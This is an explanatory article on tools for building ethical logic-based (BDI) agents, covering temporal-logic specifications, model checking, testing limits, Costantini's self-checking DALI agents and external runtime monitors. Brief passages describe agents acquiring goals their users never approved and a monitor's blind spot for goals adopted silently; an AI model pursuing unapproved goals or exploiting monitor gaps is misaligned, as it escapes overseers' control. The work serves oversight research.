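# Toolkits for building trustworthy and ethical behaviour into logic-based agents

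## Logic-based agents and why their developers need special tools

A logic-based agent is a computer program that decides what to do by drawing inferences from explicitly written beliefs, goals and rules. The best-known design organises the program around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), three notions from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. Developers have proposed BDI agents for healthcare, drone coordination and cybersecurity, and the carmaker Daimler built a prototype that used them to run a business process.

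Some of these agents act where they can hurt people or break the law. Their developers need a way to write ethical and legal constraints into them, and some reason to be confident that the agents will comply. Several research groups have built toolkits for this, including rule editors, programs that search an agent's possible behaviour for violations, and components that supervise the agent while it runs.

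Logic-based agents suit this work because a developer can inspect their reasons for acting. A neural network can also act on its own, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) observe in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that the reasons for its actions are often opaque. A BDI agent's stored beliefs, goals and plans show why it chose one action over another.

### One small agent at work

The mental terms are convenient labels for parts of the program. A belief is a stored statement that the program treats as true, though it may be wrong. A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) illustrates the design with an agent that has the goal of getting home and three plans for doing so.

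| Plan | Usable when | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | a train is imminent | walk to station; check that the train is on time; catch train; walk home |
| B | it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
| C | always | walk to bus stop; check that buses are running; catch bus; walk home |

The agent repeats a cycle of three phases, called sense, deliberation and act in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026). In the sense phase, it collects sensor readings and messages and updates its beliefs. For example, it might now believe that a train is imminent, that it is raining and that it has a bicycle. Changes of belief and new goals join a queue of events.

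In the deliberation phase, the agent takes one event from the queue, here the new goal of getting home, and looks up the plans written for that event. All three match. It then tests their conditions, and the rain rules out plan B. The agent picks plan A from the remaining two and adopts it as an intention. In the act phase, it carries out a single step, the walk to the station, and the cycle begins again.

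At the station, the second step fails because the trains are late. When a plan fails, most BDI platforms set it aside, recheck the conditions of the other plans and try one that fits. It is still raining, so the agent walks to the bus stop. If the rain had stopped, it might have cycled. No programmer wrote the sequence "station, delay, bus stop, bus". It resulted from three short plans and a rule about retrying, and a larger agent produces many sequences that its programmers never pictured.

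### Where an ethical constraint can sit

Suppose the law forbids the agent to ride a train without a ticket. The programmer can put this rule into the plans by adding a ticket check to plan A just before "catch train". This is quick, but the check must be repeated in every plan that involves trains. BDI programming encourages people to add new plans without changing the old ones, and whoever later adds a plan D must remember to include the check.

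A filter between deliberation and action keeps the rule in one place. It checks every action the agent chooses and blocks "catch train" unless the agent believes it has a ticket. The agent treats a blocked action as a failed step and tries another plan. Because the filter relies on the agent's belief, it will let an agent board if the agent mistakes a receipt for a ticket.

The third place is outside the agent. A separate program, called a monitor, reads the stream of events and reports any ride that no ticket covers. The monitor's developers don't have to change the agent's code, or even trust it. A monitor that also blocks, replaces or adds actions is called an enforcer.

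Filters and external watchers are what Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, calls constraint-based ethical systems, in which one sub-system guides or restrains the rest. Systems in her other category, global ethical systems, treat every decision as an ethical one, so a check has to cover all of the agent's reasoning.

### Implicitly and explicitly ethical agents

None of the three versions of the ticket rule requires the agent to reason about right and wrong. Most of the field uses a distinction from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) separates four kinds of agent. Ethical-impact agents only have ethical consequences, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum. Explicit ethical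 agents process ethical information about many situations, apply general principles to them and resolve conflicts between those principles. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the standard example.

The ticket agent with its filter is implicitly ethical. An explicitly ethical version would have other rules besides the ticket rule, such as a duty to help people in danger, and might board without a ticket because a passenger on the train has collapsed. Moor allows that the difference between the two may be a matter of degree.

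Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, think Moor draws this distinction in the wrong place. His test requires examining the agent's internal logic, and many artificial agents are too complex and opaque for that. Dyrkolbotn et al. propose a test that an outside observer can apply. An agent is explicitly ethical if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. An agent is therefore still implicit if it picks the best option from a table of utilities, however good its choices, or if someone has proved in advance that it will behave well.

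The complaint about opacity has less force against logic-based agents, because a person can read their rules. The demand for unpredictability is also awkward for developers, because an agent whose behaviour has been proved would count as implicit rather than explicit. Usage of these terms has not settled, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite a 2016 system by Dennis and her co-workers as an implicit agent, while Dennis uses the word "explicitly" to describe her group's work. The point Dyrkolbotn and colleagues make about evidence does apply in practice. A developer has to show that an implicit agent never takes certain actions, or that an explicit agent always takes certain considerations into account.

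### Saying precisely what the agent must do

Temporal logic gives "never" and "always" the exact meanings a computer needs to check them. It describes a run of the agent as a sequence of states and adds operators about time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). In linear temporal logic, or LTL, `□p` means that p holds now and in every later state, `◇p` means that p holds now or in some later state, and `p U q` means that q holds at some point and p holds in every state before it. Three formulas for the travelling agent illustrate these operators.

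- `□(catch_train → has_ticket)`: at every moment, if the agent catches a train, it has a ticket. The formula `□¬(catch_train ∧ ¬has_ticket)` says the same with "never".
- `□(want_home → ◇at_home)`: whenever the agent wants to be home, it gets there sooner or later.
- `¬catch_train U has_ticket`: the agent catches no train until it has a ticket, and at some point it does have one.

The first formula is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach. The second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of behaviour can break it, because the agent might still get home later. A monitor can therefore detect a ticketless ride as soon as it happens, but it can never detect a violation of the second formula. Developers often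 solve this problem by adding a deadline, since "home within two hours" is a safety property. The third formula has a safety part and a liveness part.

Specifications usually need both kinds of formula. An agent that never moves satisfies the first. The second is too strict, because giving up may be the right course on a day with late trains, a bus strike and steady rain. Winikoff and Cranefield stress this difference between success and correctness. A traffic controller that turns every signal at a junction green may have achieved its goal, but it has behaved terribly. One that fails to route cars over a blocked bridge has behaved correctly. A better second formula would be `□(want_home → ◇(at_home ∨ reports_failure))`.

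### Four ways to check

Model checking automatically searches every state that a model can reach to test whether a property holds. It either proves the property or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. In an example from Dennis, an agent stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations of these beliefs to confirm that the agent always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. In larger agents the combinations multiply until the search becomes unmanageable, a problem known as state explosion. Many checkers also accept only their own input language, so someone has to re-model the agent, at least partly by hand. Costantini (2020) points out in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that nothing guarantees that the new model matches the original. Fisher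 and colleagues avoid the translation by running the checker on the agent program itself. This can show that the agent never picks an option that it believes to be unsafe, but not that its beliefs are true.

Theorem proving uses deduction instead of search. The developer writes a logical formula that describes all possible executions of the agent and tries to deduce the property from it. One proof can cover infinitely many states, but a skilled person often has to guide it. The method is most useful for parts that many agents share. Costantini and her co-workers used it to prove that the interpreter for DALI, a logic language for programming agents, conforms to the language's formal definition, and proofs about individual DALI agents can build on that result.

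Testing runs the agent in chosen scenarios and compares its behaviour with the specification. It exercises the real code and requires no expertise in logic, but it leaves scenarios that nobody ran unexamined. BDI agents are also hard to run in simulation because most simulators use a much simpler model of an agent, so developers often maintain one version of the program for simulation and another for deployment. Baiardi and colleagues report that the field still has no general, practical way to test the code that will be deployed in simulation first. They built a prototype that does this for one BDI framework, and found in a drone scenario that a coarse simulation of the agent's cycle can give misleading results.

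Runtime monitoring examines only the run in progress, so it avoids the state explosion and can deal with events that nobody foresaw. That matters for agents that learn new rules, and for open multi-agent systems, which agents built by different parties can join or leave at any time. Costantini argues that checks before deployment cannot be enough in such cases, and her toolkit has agents check themselves while running. However, a monitor that only reports violations does so after the agent has broken the rule.

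### Why testing alone falls short

People trust most software because it has been tested. To explain why agents need more than testing, Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths an agent can take when pursuing a goal. A path is one complete sequence of actions, including failed ones, from when the agent takes up the goal until it achieves it or runs out of plans. They used path coverage, which requires at least one test per path, because an agent's history affects what it does next. For example, pursuing a goal at the outset is different from pursuing it after another plan has been partly carried out and failed.

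Take an idealised program in which every goal has two plans and every plan, except those at the bottom, has two sub-goals with an action before, between and after them. Suppose that each plan for a goal can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. An agent that never retries can achieve the goal in 2*s* ways. An agent that retries can also fail with one plan and then succeed with the other, which adds 2*fs* ways. A plan in turn needs both its sub-goals, so the number of ways to achieve a sub-goal gets squared on the way up. Their formulas give these totals:

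| Layers of goals | Successful paths, no retrying | Successful paths, with retrying | Failed paths, with retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

The three-layer program is small, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, but covering its paths at a thousand tests a second would take nearly 800 years.

Switching off retrying would reduce the number of paths, but retrying makes these agents robust. In a three-layer program with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, where each action has a 5% chance of failing, the agent misses its main goal 72% of the time without retrying and 0.81% of the time with it. This low failure rate makes testing even harder, because the many paths that end in failure seldom occur.

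Real programs are less regular than this. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore counted paths in the Daimler prototype, whose published diagram has 57 goals. They found 294,912 successful paths without retrying and, with retrying, between a trillion and 300 billion billion, depending on the number of actions assumed in each plan.

One objection is that path coverage is a very demanding standard for any program. This has some weight, since an ordinary procedural program of 62 statements, without loops, can in an extreme case have about seven billion paths, though typical programs have far fewer. Winikoff later addressed the objection in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017) by applying branch coverage, which requires the tests to exercise each choice in the program at least once. The same 62-action agent then needs 141 tests, while an ordinary program of that size needs at most 62, or 122 if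 about one statement in a hundred handles exceptions. BDI programs were harder to test in three of the four sizes he compared, and easier in the fourth.

A developer can feasibly test every part of a BDI agent, but not every sequence in which those parts might run. Tests that achieve branch coverage, generally regarded as the minimum, can therefore easily miss ethical faults that appear only in certain sequences. For example, one test may cover an errand that uses up the agent's money and another the train ride home, while no test runs the errand before the ride, when the agent would be unable to pay the fare.

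Newer agents that run on language models have a similar problem. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined existing tests for agent harnesses, the conventional code that surrounds the model. It found that the tests fully covered 14 of 98 conditions that steer the agent's overall workflow and left 62 uncovered. The paper points to the difficulty of recreating the earlier interactions that such conditions depend on. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard yet for when an agent has been tested enough.

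### The jobs of a toolkit

A toolkit for ethical agents must first provide a way to write constraints down, because the people who know what the law or decency requires seldom write temporal logic. The constraints then need to be checked for conflicts, which are much easier to discover before the agent is built. For example, "never travel without a ticket" and "take the first train to anyone in danger" are each reasonable, but an agent can't follow both if the ticket machine is broken when someone needs help.

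Developers next check the agent against its constraints, by proof or exhaustive search if the program is small enough and by testing if it is not. Once the agent is running, they need tools to monitor it, because it will encounter events that no model included. They also need tools to correct it, whether by blocking the ride, switching to another plan or sending the rule back to its authors. When something still goes wrong, the toolkit must explain what the agent did and which beliefs and rules it acted on, so that investigators can find the fault and establish who is responsible.

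## Costantini's toolkit: agents that check themselves while running

Stefania Costantini, a computer scientist at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, wants agents to supervise themselves while they run. In *Trustworthiness and Safety for Intelligent Ethical Logical Agents*, Costantini, De Gasperis and colleagues (2018) proposed that an agent monitor its own behaviour against temporal-logic properties. In *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behavior in intelligent logical agents*, Costantini (2020) set out to turn such techniques into a "toolkit" for developers. She published an extended journal version in 2022.

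Costantini thinks checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn or for open multi-agent systems. She also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that experience may lead an agent to develop new goals that conflict with the principles its designer tried to build in.

Checks made before an agent runs can be uninformative even when its rules never change. Suppose an agent draws water from a tank that other agents refill, and the level must never fall below a minimum. Refills and withdrawals can come in any order and any amount. A proof made beforehand would show only that the tank stays full enough if refills are generous and withdrawals modest, which the developer already knew. While running, the agent can compare the actual level with the minimum. Costantini still wants developers to verify what they can in advance, and she leaves to future work the question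 of which properties should be verified beforehand and which should be checked at run time.

She built her prototype in DALI, a language that extends Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and an interpreter answers queries by chaining them together. DALI adds events and a record of them, as Bordini, Costantini and colleagues (2024) explain in *From pure Prolog to logic Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*. An external event, such as a doorbell, triggers a reaction. An internal event is a conclusion that the interpreter tests for at a set frequency, so the agent can act without an outside prompt. After each reaction or action, the agent stores a time-stamped record called a past event. In one example, a butler agent opens a door only if it has a record of having closed it.

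### Allowing or blocking a single action

The first part of the toolkit is a pair of meta-rules, meaning rules about the agent's own actions. A `solve` rule states when an action may go ahead, and a `solve_not` rule states when the agent must not take it. For the travelling agent of the previous section, they might look like this:

```
solve(board(T))     :- role(passenger), has_ticket(T).
solve(board(T))     :- role(paramedic), context(emergency).
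solve_not(board(T)) :- context(platform_closed).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". A passenger may board with a ticket, a paramedic may board without one in an emergency, and nobody may board when the platform is closed.

The interpreter applies these rules automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to call them from each plan. When a plan reaches `board(T)`, the interpreter pauses and constructs a name for the action, because ordinary logical rules can refer to objects but not to parts of the program. It then looks for meta-rules about that name (upward reflection). The action is allowed if no `solve_not` rule succeeds and, where `solve` rules exist, at least one of them succeeds. Control then returns to the plan (downward reflection), and the agent either boards or treats the step as failed.

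This adds context and role to the previous section's filter between deliberation and action. Costantini illustrates why both are needed with an agent that confronts a suspected criminal. In a video game, the agent may shoot unless small children are watching. In real life, a citizen may shout or call the police, and a police officer may make an arrest.

The agent carries out any action for which the developer wrote no meta-rule. This default is risky for an agent that can learn new actions. A developer could add a `solve` rule that covers every action and succeeds only for those on an approved list.

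The meta-rules also rely on a separate definition of what is ethical. Costantini's example calls a predicate named `ethical` and leaves its definition to the developer. Her group has worked on learning such definitions from annotated examples, at first for customer-service chatbots. If a learned definition is wrong, the filter would enforce the mistake. She describes the toolkit as mainly a way of building implicitly ethical agents.

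### Properties that hold over a stretch of time

A meta-rule checks one action at one moment. For requirements that extend over time, Costantini uses an interval logic called A-ILTL (Agent-Oriented Interval LTL), which adds start and end points to the operators of linear temporal logic.

| Operator | Form in DALI | True when |
|---|---|---|
| F<sub>m,n</sub> φ | `EVENTUALLY(m,n;k) φ` | φ holds in at least one state from m to n |
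| G<sub>m,n</sub> φ | `ALWAYS(m,n;k) φ` | φ holds in every state from m to n |
| N<sub>m,n</sub> φ | `NEVER(m,n;k) φ` | φ holds in no state from m to n |

The number *k* sets how often the agent checks. In one of Costantini's examples, a heating controller must keep offices between 19 and 21 degrees from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and checks this every ten minutes. The developer uses the symbol `÷` to attach a repair, which the agent runs if the check fails. In this example, the repair adjusts the temperature using whichever energy source is cheapest at that hour.

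An end point gives "eventually" the deadline that a monitor needs: `EVENTUALLY(17:00, 19:00) at_home` has failed if the agent is still out after seven.

*Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini 2021, first presented in 2012) gives a longer list of operators and defines the states they range over. A new state begins when an event affects the agent. Each state consists of the agent's history, its program at that point and the program's logical consequences. Because the program can differ between states, a constraint still applies after the agent learns or drops a rule. The formulas use the time on the agent's own clock, and an event "happens" when the agent perceives it.

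The 2022 version forbids putting one temporal operator inside another. This rules out the formula `□(want_home → ◇at_home)` from the previous section, which has an "eventually" inside an "always". In DALI the condition must also be a plain conjunction, meaning statements joined by "and". With these restrictions, the agent needs no theorem prover for temporal logic. It evaluates a simple condition at intervals and keeps track of the time.

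### What happens between two checks

Periodic checks can miss a breach. If the water tank must never hold less than 100 litres and the agent checks it every ten minutes, the level can fall below 100 litres and recover between checks.

| Time | Event | Level (litres) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | none | 130 | passes |
| 12:03 | agent draws 50 litres | 80 | none due |
| 12:07 | another agent adds 60 litres | 140 | none due |
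| 12:10 | none | 140 | passes |

The level was too low for four minutes and no check failed. The agent still complied with the formal definition, because a constraint with frequency *k* applies only to the states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>k</sub>, *s*<sub>2k</sub> and so on, and the level was fine in all of those. An investigator who sees no failed checks in the record should therefore ask how far apart the checks were.

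Costantini offers two remedies. The developer can check more often, since a check every three minutes would catch any four-minute breach. Or the developer can set a more cautious limit. If the agent can draw at most 50 litres between checks, a tank that passes a check with a limit of 150 will still hold at least 100 litres at the next. The reading of 130 at 12:00 would then have failed, and a repair could have blocked the withdrawal. The developer must know how short a breach can be to use the first remedy, and how fast the level can fall to use the second. The second also leaves 50 litres that the agent may never use.

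Neither remedy suits a single forbidden act, such as boarding a train without a ticket. Boarding takes a moment and has no safety margin to widen, and a later check could find the ride among the past events only after the agent had broken the law. A `solve_not` rule suits such a ban better because the interpreter checks it at every attempt.

More frequent checks also take time from the agent's other work. Costantini estimates the worst-case cost of one round of checks, assuming that all constraints have the same frequency, as

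O((*f* · *m*) + *f* · (*if_eval* + *max_eval* + *if_viol_or_broken*))

where *f* is the number of constraints and *m* the time to fetch one from memory. The other three terms are the time to decide whether a constraint needs evaluating now, the longest time to evaluate one, and the time to work out whether it has failed and in which way. Repairs cost extra. If 200 constraints take five milliseconds each, a round lasts one second. That hardly matters every ten minutes, but a round every two seconds would occupy half the agent's time.

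The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of constraints, which is mild compared with the state explosion in model checking. But two of the terms involve searching the agent's history, so they may grow as the history does unless the developer lets old events expire. Costantini advises developers to keep constraints few and to match how often they are checked to how fast the environment changes.

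### Triggers, excuses and repairs

Many duties begin with an event and lapse if something exceptional occurs. Costantini writes these as evolutionary expressions, which have up to five parts:

1. past events that trigger the check
2. an A-ILTL condition that must then hold
3. future events that the developer expects and that should not affect the condition
4. breaking events, after which the condition need no longer hold
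5. repairs

The trigger can express some of what the ban on nesting rules out. For example, "Whenever the agent wants to be home, it gets there within two hours" can be written with the past event `want_home` at time T as the trigger for `EVENTUALLY(T, T+2h) at_home`.

Her main example is a battery-powered robot that cleans and delivers packages. Recharging at time T is the trigger, and the charge must then stay above a level called `low` for six hours. Normal work is expected and does not justify a low battery. Heavy work, such as drying the floor after a pipe bursts, is a breaking event. If the charge runs low, the robot stops work. It then alerts the user to a possible fault if the expression is "violated", or goes to recharge if it is "broken".

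Suppose the robot recharges at 8:00, `low` means 20%, and the agent reads the battery at 11:00.

| Work since 8:00 | Charge at 11:00 | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 60% | holds | none |
| normal | 15% | violated | stop; alert user to a possible fault |
| heavy | 15% | broken | stop; recharge |
| heavy | 60% | depends on the definition | recharge, or none |

The second and third rows show why two repairs are useful. Both have the same battery reading, but only the second row suggests that the battery or the charging station is faulty.

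Costantini's two papers give different results for the last row. In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, an expression is broken if a breaking event has occurred and the condition also fails, so a robot with 60% charge carries on. In the 2022 paper, the breaking event alone is enough, so the same robot would go to recharge. Yet that paper still describes the "broken" repair as a response to a low battery, which fits the older definition better.

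A breaking event can also excuse a failure it didn't cause. If the battery develops a fault on the day of the flood, the robot attributes the low charge to the heavy work and alerts nobody. For an ethical duty, the developer may not want to allow any excuse, so Costantini adds a third kind of repair, which tries to stop the breaking event from defeating the duty. In her example, a traffic jam blocks an ambulance going to an accident, and the agent sends a helicopter or a boat instead, whichever will arrive sooner.

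### Two rules printed the wrong way round

Under Costantini's definition, an agent runs a repair when the attached constraint fails. The heating rule fits, and so does a rule that begins with NEVER and makes an agent retry any goal that is still possible, still in time and not yet achieved. Two other rules in the 2022 paper do the opposite of what she intends.

One of them should make the agent drop goals that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve, which is her answer to Russell's warning. Reduced to the user's approval, the printed rule has this form:

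```
ALWAYS goal(G), not user_approved(G) ÷ drop(G)
```

With ALWAYS, the constraint requires G to be an unapproved goal at all times. It holds while the agent pursues an unapproved goal, so no repair is triggered. It fails when the user has approved the goal, and the agent then drops that goal. If NEVER replaced ALWAYS, the constraint would fail when the agent has an unapproved goal, and the repair would remove it.

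The other rule, which also begins with ALWAYS, should send the robot to recharge once more than six hours have passed since its last recharge. For the first six hours the condition is false, so the constraint fails and the robot sets itself the goal of recharging again. After six hours the condition becomes true and the robot stops trying to recharge. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER corrects this rule too.

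Another problem with the goal rule is that its full version joins the designer's test and the user's test with "or", while DALI allows only "and" in conditions. Two separate NEVER rules would avoid the "or", but the developer would still have to decide whether a goal needs both kinds of approval or only one. The printed rule requires both, while one sentence of Costantini's explanation suggests that either is enough.

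Her formal sketch of the meta-rules has a similar problem of direction. In the procedure she describes, an action succeeds only if `solve` approves it. But the matching axiom, `A ← solve(A)`, makes approval sufficient without making it necessary, so it would not stop an action that `solve` had rejected.

These may be misprints that never reached the software. They still show how easily errors occur, since the rules are short and their author designed the notation. A syntax checker would accept the ALWAYS rules, and an agent would follow them as written. Costantini cites the computer scientist Kristin Rozier's view that writing the specification is the biggest bottleneck in runtime verification. A simple precaution is to test every rule on one case that should trigger the repair and one that should not. Testing an approved goal and an unapproved one would have exposed the first error.

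### What the queue experiment measured

Costantini tested her approach with an agent that manages a queue of service requests. The queue must never contain the same request twice, so that no customer gains an advantage by asking again while waiting. Her former student Alessio Paolucci wrote two versions, one almost entirely in plain Prolog, with the queue stored as a list, and one that used DALI's records of past actions. Each run added up to 500 random items and then removed them. Plain Prolog was slightly faster in small runs, and DALI was faster in larger ones. Costantini concludes that the new constructs are fast enough to use and even improve efficiency.

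The experiment measured only speed, not whether an agent notices a breach, repairs it or behaves more ethically as a result. The timings have little bearing on A-ILTL, because the printed DALI program contains none of the A-ILTL operators and looks for duplicates with an ordinary Prolog search through earlier actions. The test also left out check frequency, which Paolucci could not reproduce simply in Prolog. The timings therefore mostly compare two ways of storing a queue.

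The larger runs have another weakness. Both programs draw items at random from about 300 numbers and add them all before removing any, so a queue without duplicates can never hold more than about 300 items. On average, 500 draws produce about 243 different numbers and 257 repeats, so over half the attempted additions in the longest runs are repeats that the queue should reject. A repeat is more likely than not after 21 draws.

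The two programs also handle repeats differently. Costantini writes that the Prolog version skips them, but the printed code stores an extra, empty queue at the first repeat. The DALI version has no instruction for skipping a repeat, so the step fails and Prolog goes back to try alternatives in earlier steps. Either Paolucci ran different code, or the two programs did different work in the larger runs, where DALI appeared faster. A better test would draw from a much larger range of numbers and time the same agent with its constraints switched on and off.

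Costantini also mentions encouraging results from energy management in smart buildings, where agents with these features balanced savings against comfort room by room.

DALI used to need a licensed version of Prolog, but AAAI-DISIM-UnivAQ's *DALIA*, a launcher published under the L'Aquila group's account name, now runs it on the free SWI-Prolog. AAAI-DISIM-UnivAQ's *DALI2* (2026), released in April, is a new version of the framework with an interface to language models. The project page, lollix91's *DALI2*, lists constraints, periodic tasks and condition monitors among its features but doesn't name the A-ILTL operators, so a developer may have to build interval checks from those parts. A DALI2 agent can query a language model for advice and receive a Prolog fact in reply. Developers can't review these facts before deployment, so run-time checks become more important.

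### A monitor inside the agent or outside it

Costantini builds her checks into the agent, where they can use information that is hard to get from outside. A constraint can refer to the agent's goals and plans, so the agent can drop an unapproved goal before acting on it. The agent can also repair itself by replanning or replacing a component.

The disadvantage is that the agent and its checks can fail together. They run in the same interpreter, so a fault that stalls one can stall the other. They also share memory. For example, the butler agent infers that a door is closed from its record of closing it. If a visitor has since opened the door, a self-check based on that record will also be wrong.

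Costantini gives open systems as one of two reasons for checking at run time, but they are a strong argument for monitors outside the agent. A developer can build self-checks into her own agent, but an agent that someone else built may have none.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use an outside monitor based on trace expressions, which describe the allowed sequences of events. For a train journey, the expression could be `buy : board : alight : ε`, where the colon means "and then" and `ε` is the empty sequence. When the monitor observes `buy`, it removes that event and keeps `board : alight : ε` as the description of what may come next. If `board` comes first, the monitor reports an error because the expression doesn't allow it. It also reports an error if the system shuts down after `board`, because the journey is unfinished.

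Other operators join sequences end to end, offer alternatives, require a sequence to fit two descriptions at once, interleave independent sequences or ignore irrelevant events. An expression can also refer to itself, so it can require, for example, that any number of loans be followed by the same number of returns, which linear temporal logic cannot express. In most experiments that Costantini cites, the time to check a trace grew only in proportion to its length.

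Ferrando and colleagues use their monitor to test the assumptions behind a proof. Their example is a cruise-control agent that they model-check before deployment. To limit the number of cases, the developer might assume that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, so the proof holds only for drivers who behave that way. The developer generates both the model for the proof and a monitor that runs while the car is being driven from the same trace expression. If a driver presses both pedals at once, the monitor detects that the assumption has failed, and the car can hand control to the driver or to a failsafe system.

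*RV4JaCa* (2022) adds monitoring to JaCaMo, a platform for BDI agents, by watching the messages that agents send each other. In the journal version, a component called a sniffer observes all communication, and a second component forwards it to a separate monitor. This works for agents whose code nobody has inspected. But the monitor can check only the messages it receives, so it would miss an agent that adopts a forbidden goal without sending a message about it, which is the case Costantini's goal rule is for.

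Some recent designs combine the two positions. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025), in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, attach a temporal-logic property to a plan and insert a check into the plan before each step. A separate monitor evaluates these checks. If a step would break the property, the agent suspends the plan instead of abandoning it.

In their test, an assistant was booking a dentist's appointment for 15:00 when its user reported that the time was no longer free. The assistant suspended the booking, and the system worked out that it could resume once the user freed the time again. When that happened, the assistant finished the booking. Ferrando and Cardoso derive the condition for resuming automatically, by requiring the reverse of each event since the property first failed. They don't guarantee that a suitable condition always exists, and they assume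 that the agent can observe every relevant event.

They also limit the method to beliefs and goals, since there is no general way to undo a physical action. Even undoing a belief may not satisfy a property that says something must never happen. The property in the dentist example is that the time never becomes blocked during the booking. Under the formal rules, the resumed plan keeps a record in which the time became blocked, so on a strict reading it would be suspended again immediately. A developer who wants the plan to resume should state the property as "do not book while the time is blocked".

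*Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) replaces yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. It combines live operational data with probabilistic verification to estimate the effect of each decision as the agent makes it.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system that lets developers combine several monitors for agents driven by language models. The monitors share one stream of events, but each receives its own selection of them, and the system combines their verdicts. In one example, a temporal monitor requires approval and a recent backup point before the agent makes a repair, while another monitor inspects the contents and destination of the agent's report. A developer could divide the checks on the travelling agent in a similar way. A self-check would remove goals that the user never approved, and a monitor run by the railway would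 compare boardings with ticket sales, using the railway's own records instead of the agent's beliefs.

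## MCAPL: checking an agent's ethical choices before deployment

MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) checks an agent before it runs, whereas Costantini's checks begin when the agent starts running. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues developed the framework, first at the University of Liverpool and later at Manchester. It searches every decision a BDI agent could make, whatever information the agent might receive. The group has used it to prove that an agent flying an unmanned aircraft picks the least unethical plan it has, and that a robot's ethical module applies its rules in the right order.

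### Running the agent's program inside the checker

BDI languages differ in what they mean by a goal or a plan, so a checker written for one is little use for another. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) put a shared layer between the languages and the checker, called the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). It is a set of Java components for building interpreters. The components include beliefs, goals, plans, intentions and the common steps of the reasoning cycle, and a developer combines them to match a language's formal definition. Writing and debugging an interpreter took about one week for SAAPL and two for GOAL.

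The second part of MCAPL is a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends an existing checker for Java programs. An ordinary Java system runs a program once, but AJPF also records every point where the run could have gone another way. When the run ends or reaches a state AJPF has already explored, AJPF goes back to the last recorded point and tries the next possibility. The interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run the agent in it and explore all the agent's decisions.

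The guarantee still depends on the interpreter. Dennis and colleagues have not proved that their interpreters match the languages' formal definitions, and their GOAL interpreter implements a variant of the published language. A developer who checks an agent on one interpreter and deploys it on another can't assume the proof still holds.

### Properties about beliefs, goals and actions

AJPF's property language adds five operators to linear temporal logic. The examples use the travelling agent from earlier.

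| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `B(ag, f)` | agent *ag* believes *f* | `B(traveller, has_ticket)` |
| `G(ag, f)` | *ag* has the goal *f* | `G(traveller, at_home)` |
| `I(ag, f)` | *ag* has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it | `I(traveller, at_home)` |
| `A(ag, f)` | the last action to change the environment was *f*, by *ag* | `A(traveller, catch_train)` |
| `P(f)` | *f* holds in the environment that the agent perceives | `P(raining)` |

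The ticket rule becomes `□(A(traveller, catch_train) → B(traveller, has_ticket))`. If AJPF proves it, the agent never catches a train without believing that it has a ticket. That belief could still be false, for example if the agent has mistaken a receipt for a ticket.

The operators can't be nested, so a developer can't write a property about what one agent believes another agent believes. To save time, AJPF usually tests properties only at the end of a full reasoning cycle, so it would miss a belief that appears and disappears within one cycle.

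### Every combination of perceptions

An agent's decisions depend on its surroundings, which no model captures completely. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) avoid modelling those surroundings in detail. The developer reads the agent's program and lists the perceptions that can affect it. AJPF then tries every combination of these perceptions whenever the agent checks its surroundings. The travelling agent might or might not perceive each of rain, a bicycle, an imminent train and a ticket, which gives 16 combinations, and any of them can follow any other.

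A property proved this way holds however the weather and the railway behave. However, the checker may raise false alarms by returning counterexamples that could never happen, such as a ticket vanishing while the agent is holding it. The developer can rule this out by adding an assumption about tickets, and that assumption then becomes an explicit part of the result.

The method also changes what the developer proves. A conventional safety property has the form `□¬bad`. Dennis and colleagues replace it with `□B¬bad`, which they paraphrase as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is stricter than the paraphrase because it requires the agent to believe at all times that nothing bad is happening. An agent that never looks for danger would satisfy the paraphrase, because it would never believe it is in danger.

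### ETHAN: choosing the least bad plan

The group applied this method to ethics with ETHAN, an extension of its own BDI language, Gwendolen. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presented the prototype. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) revisited the approach and described the resulting agent as one that picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

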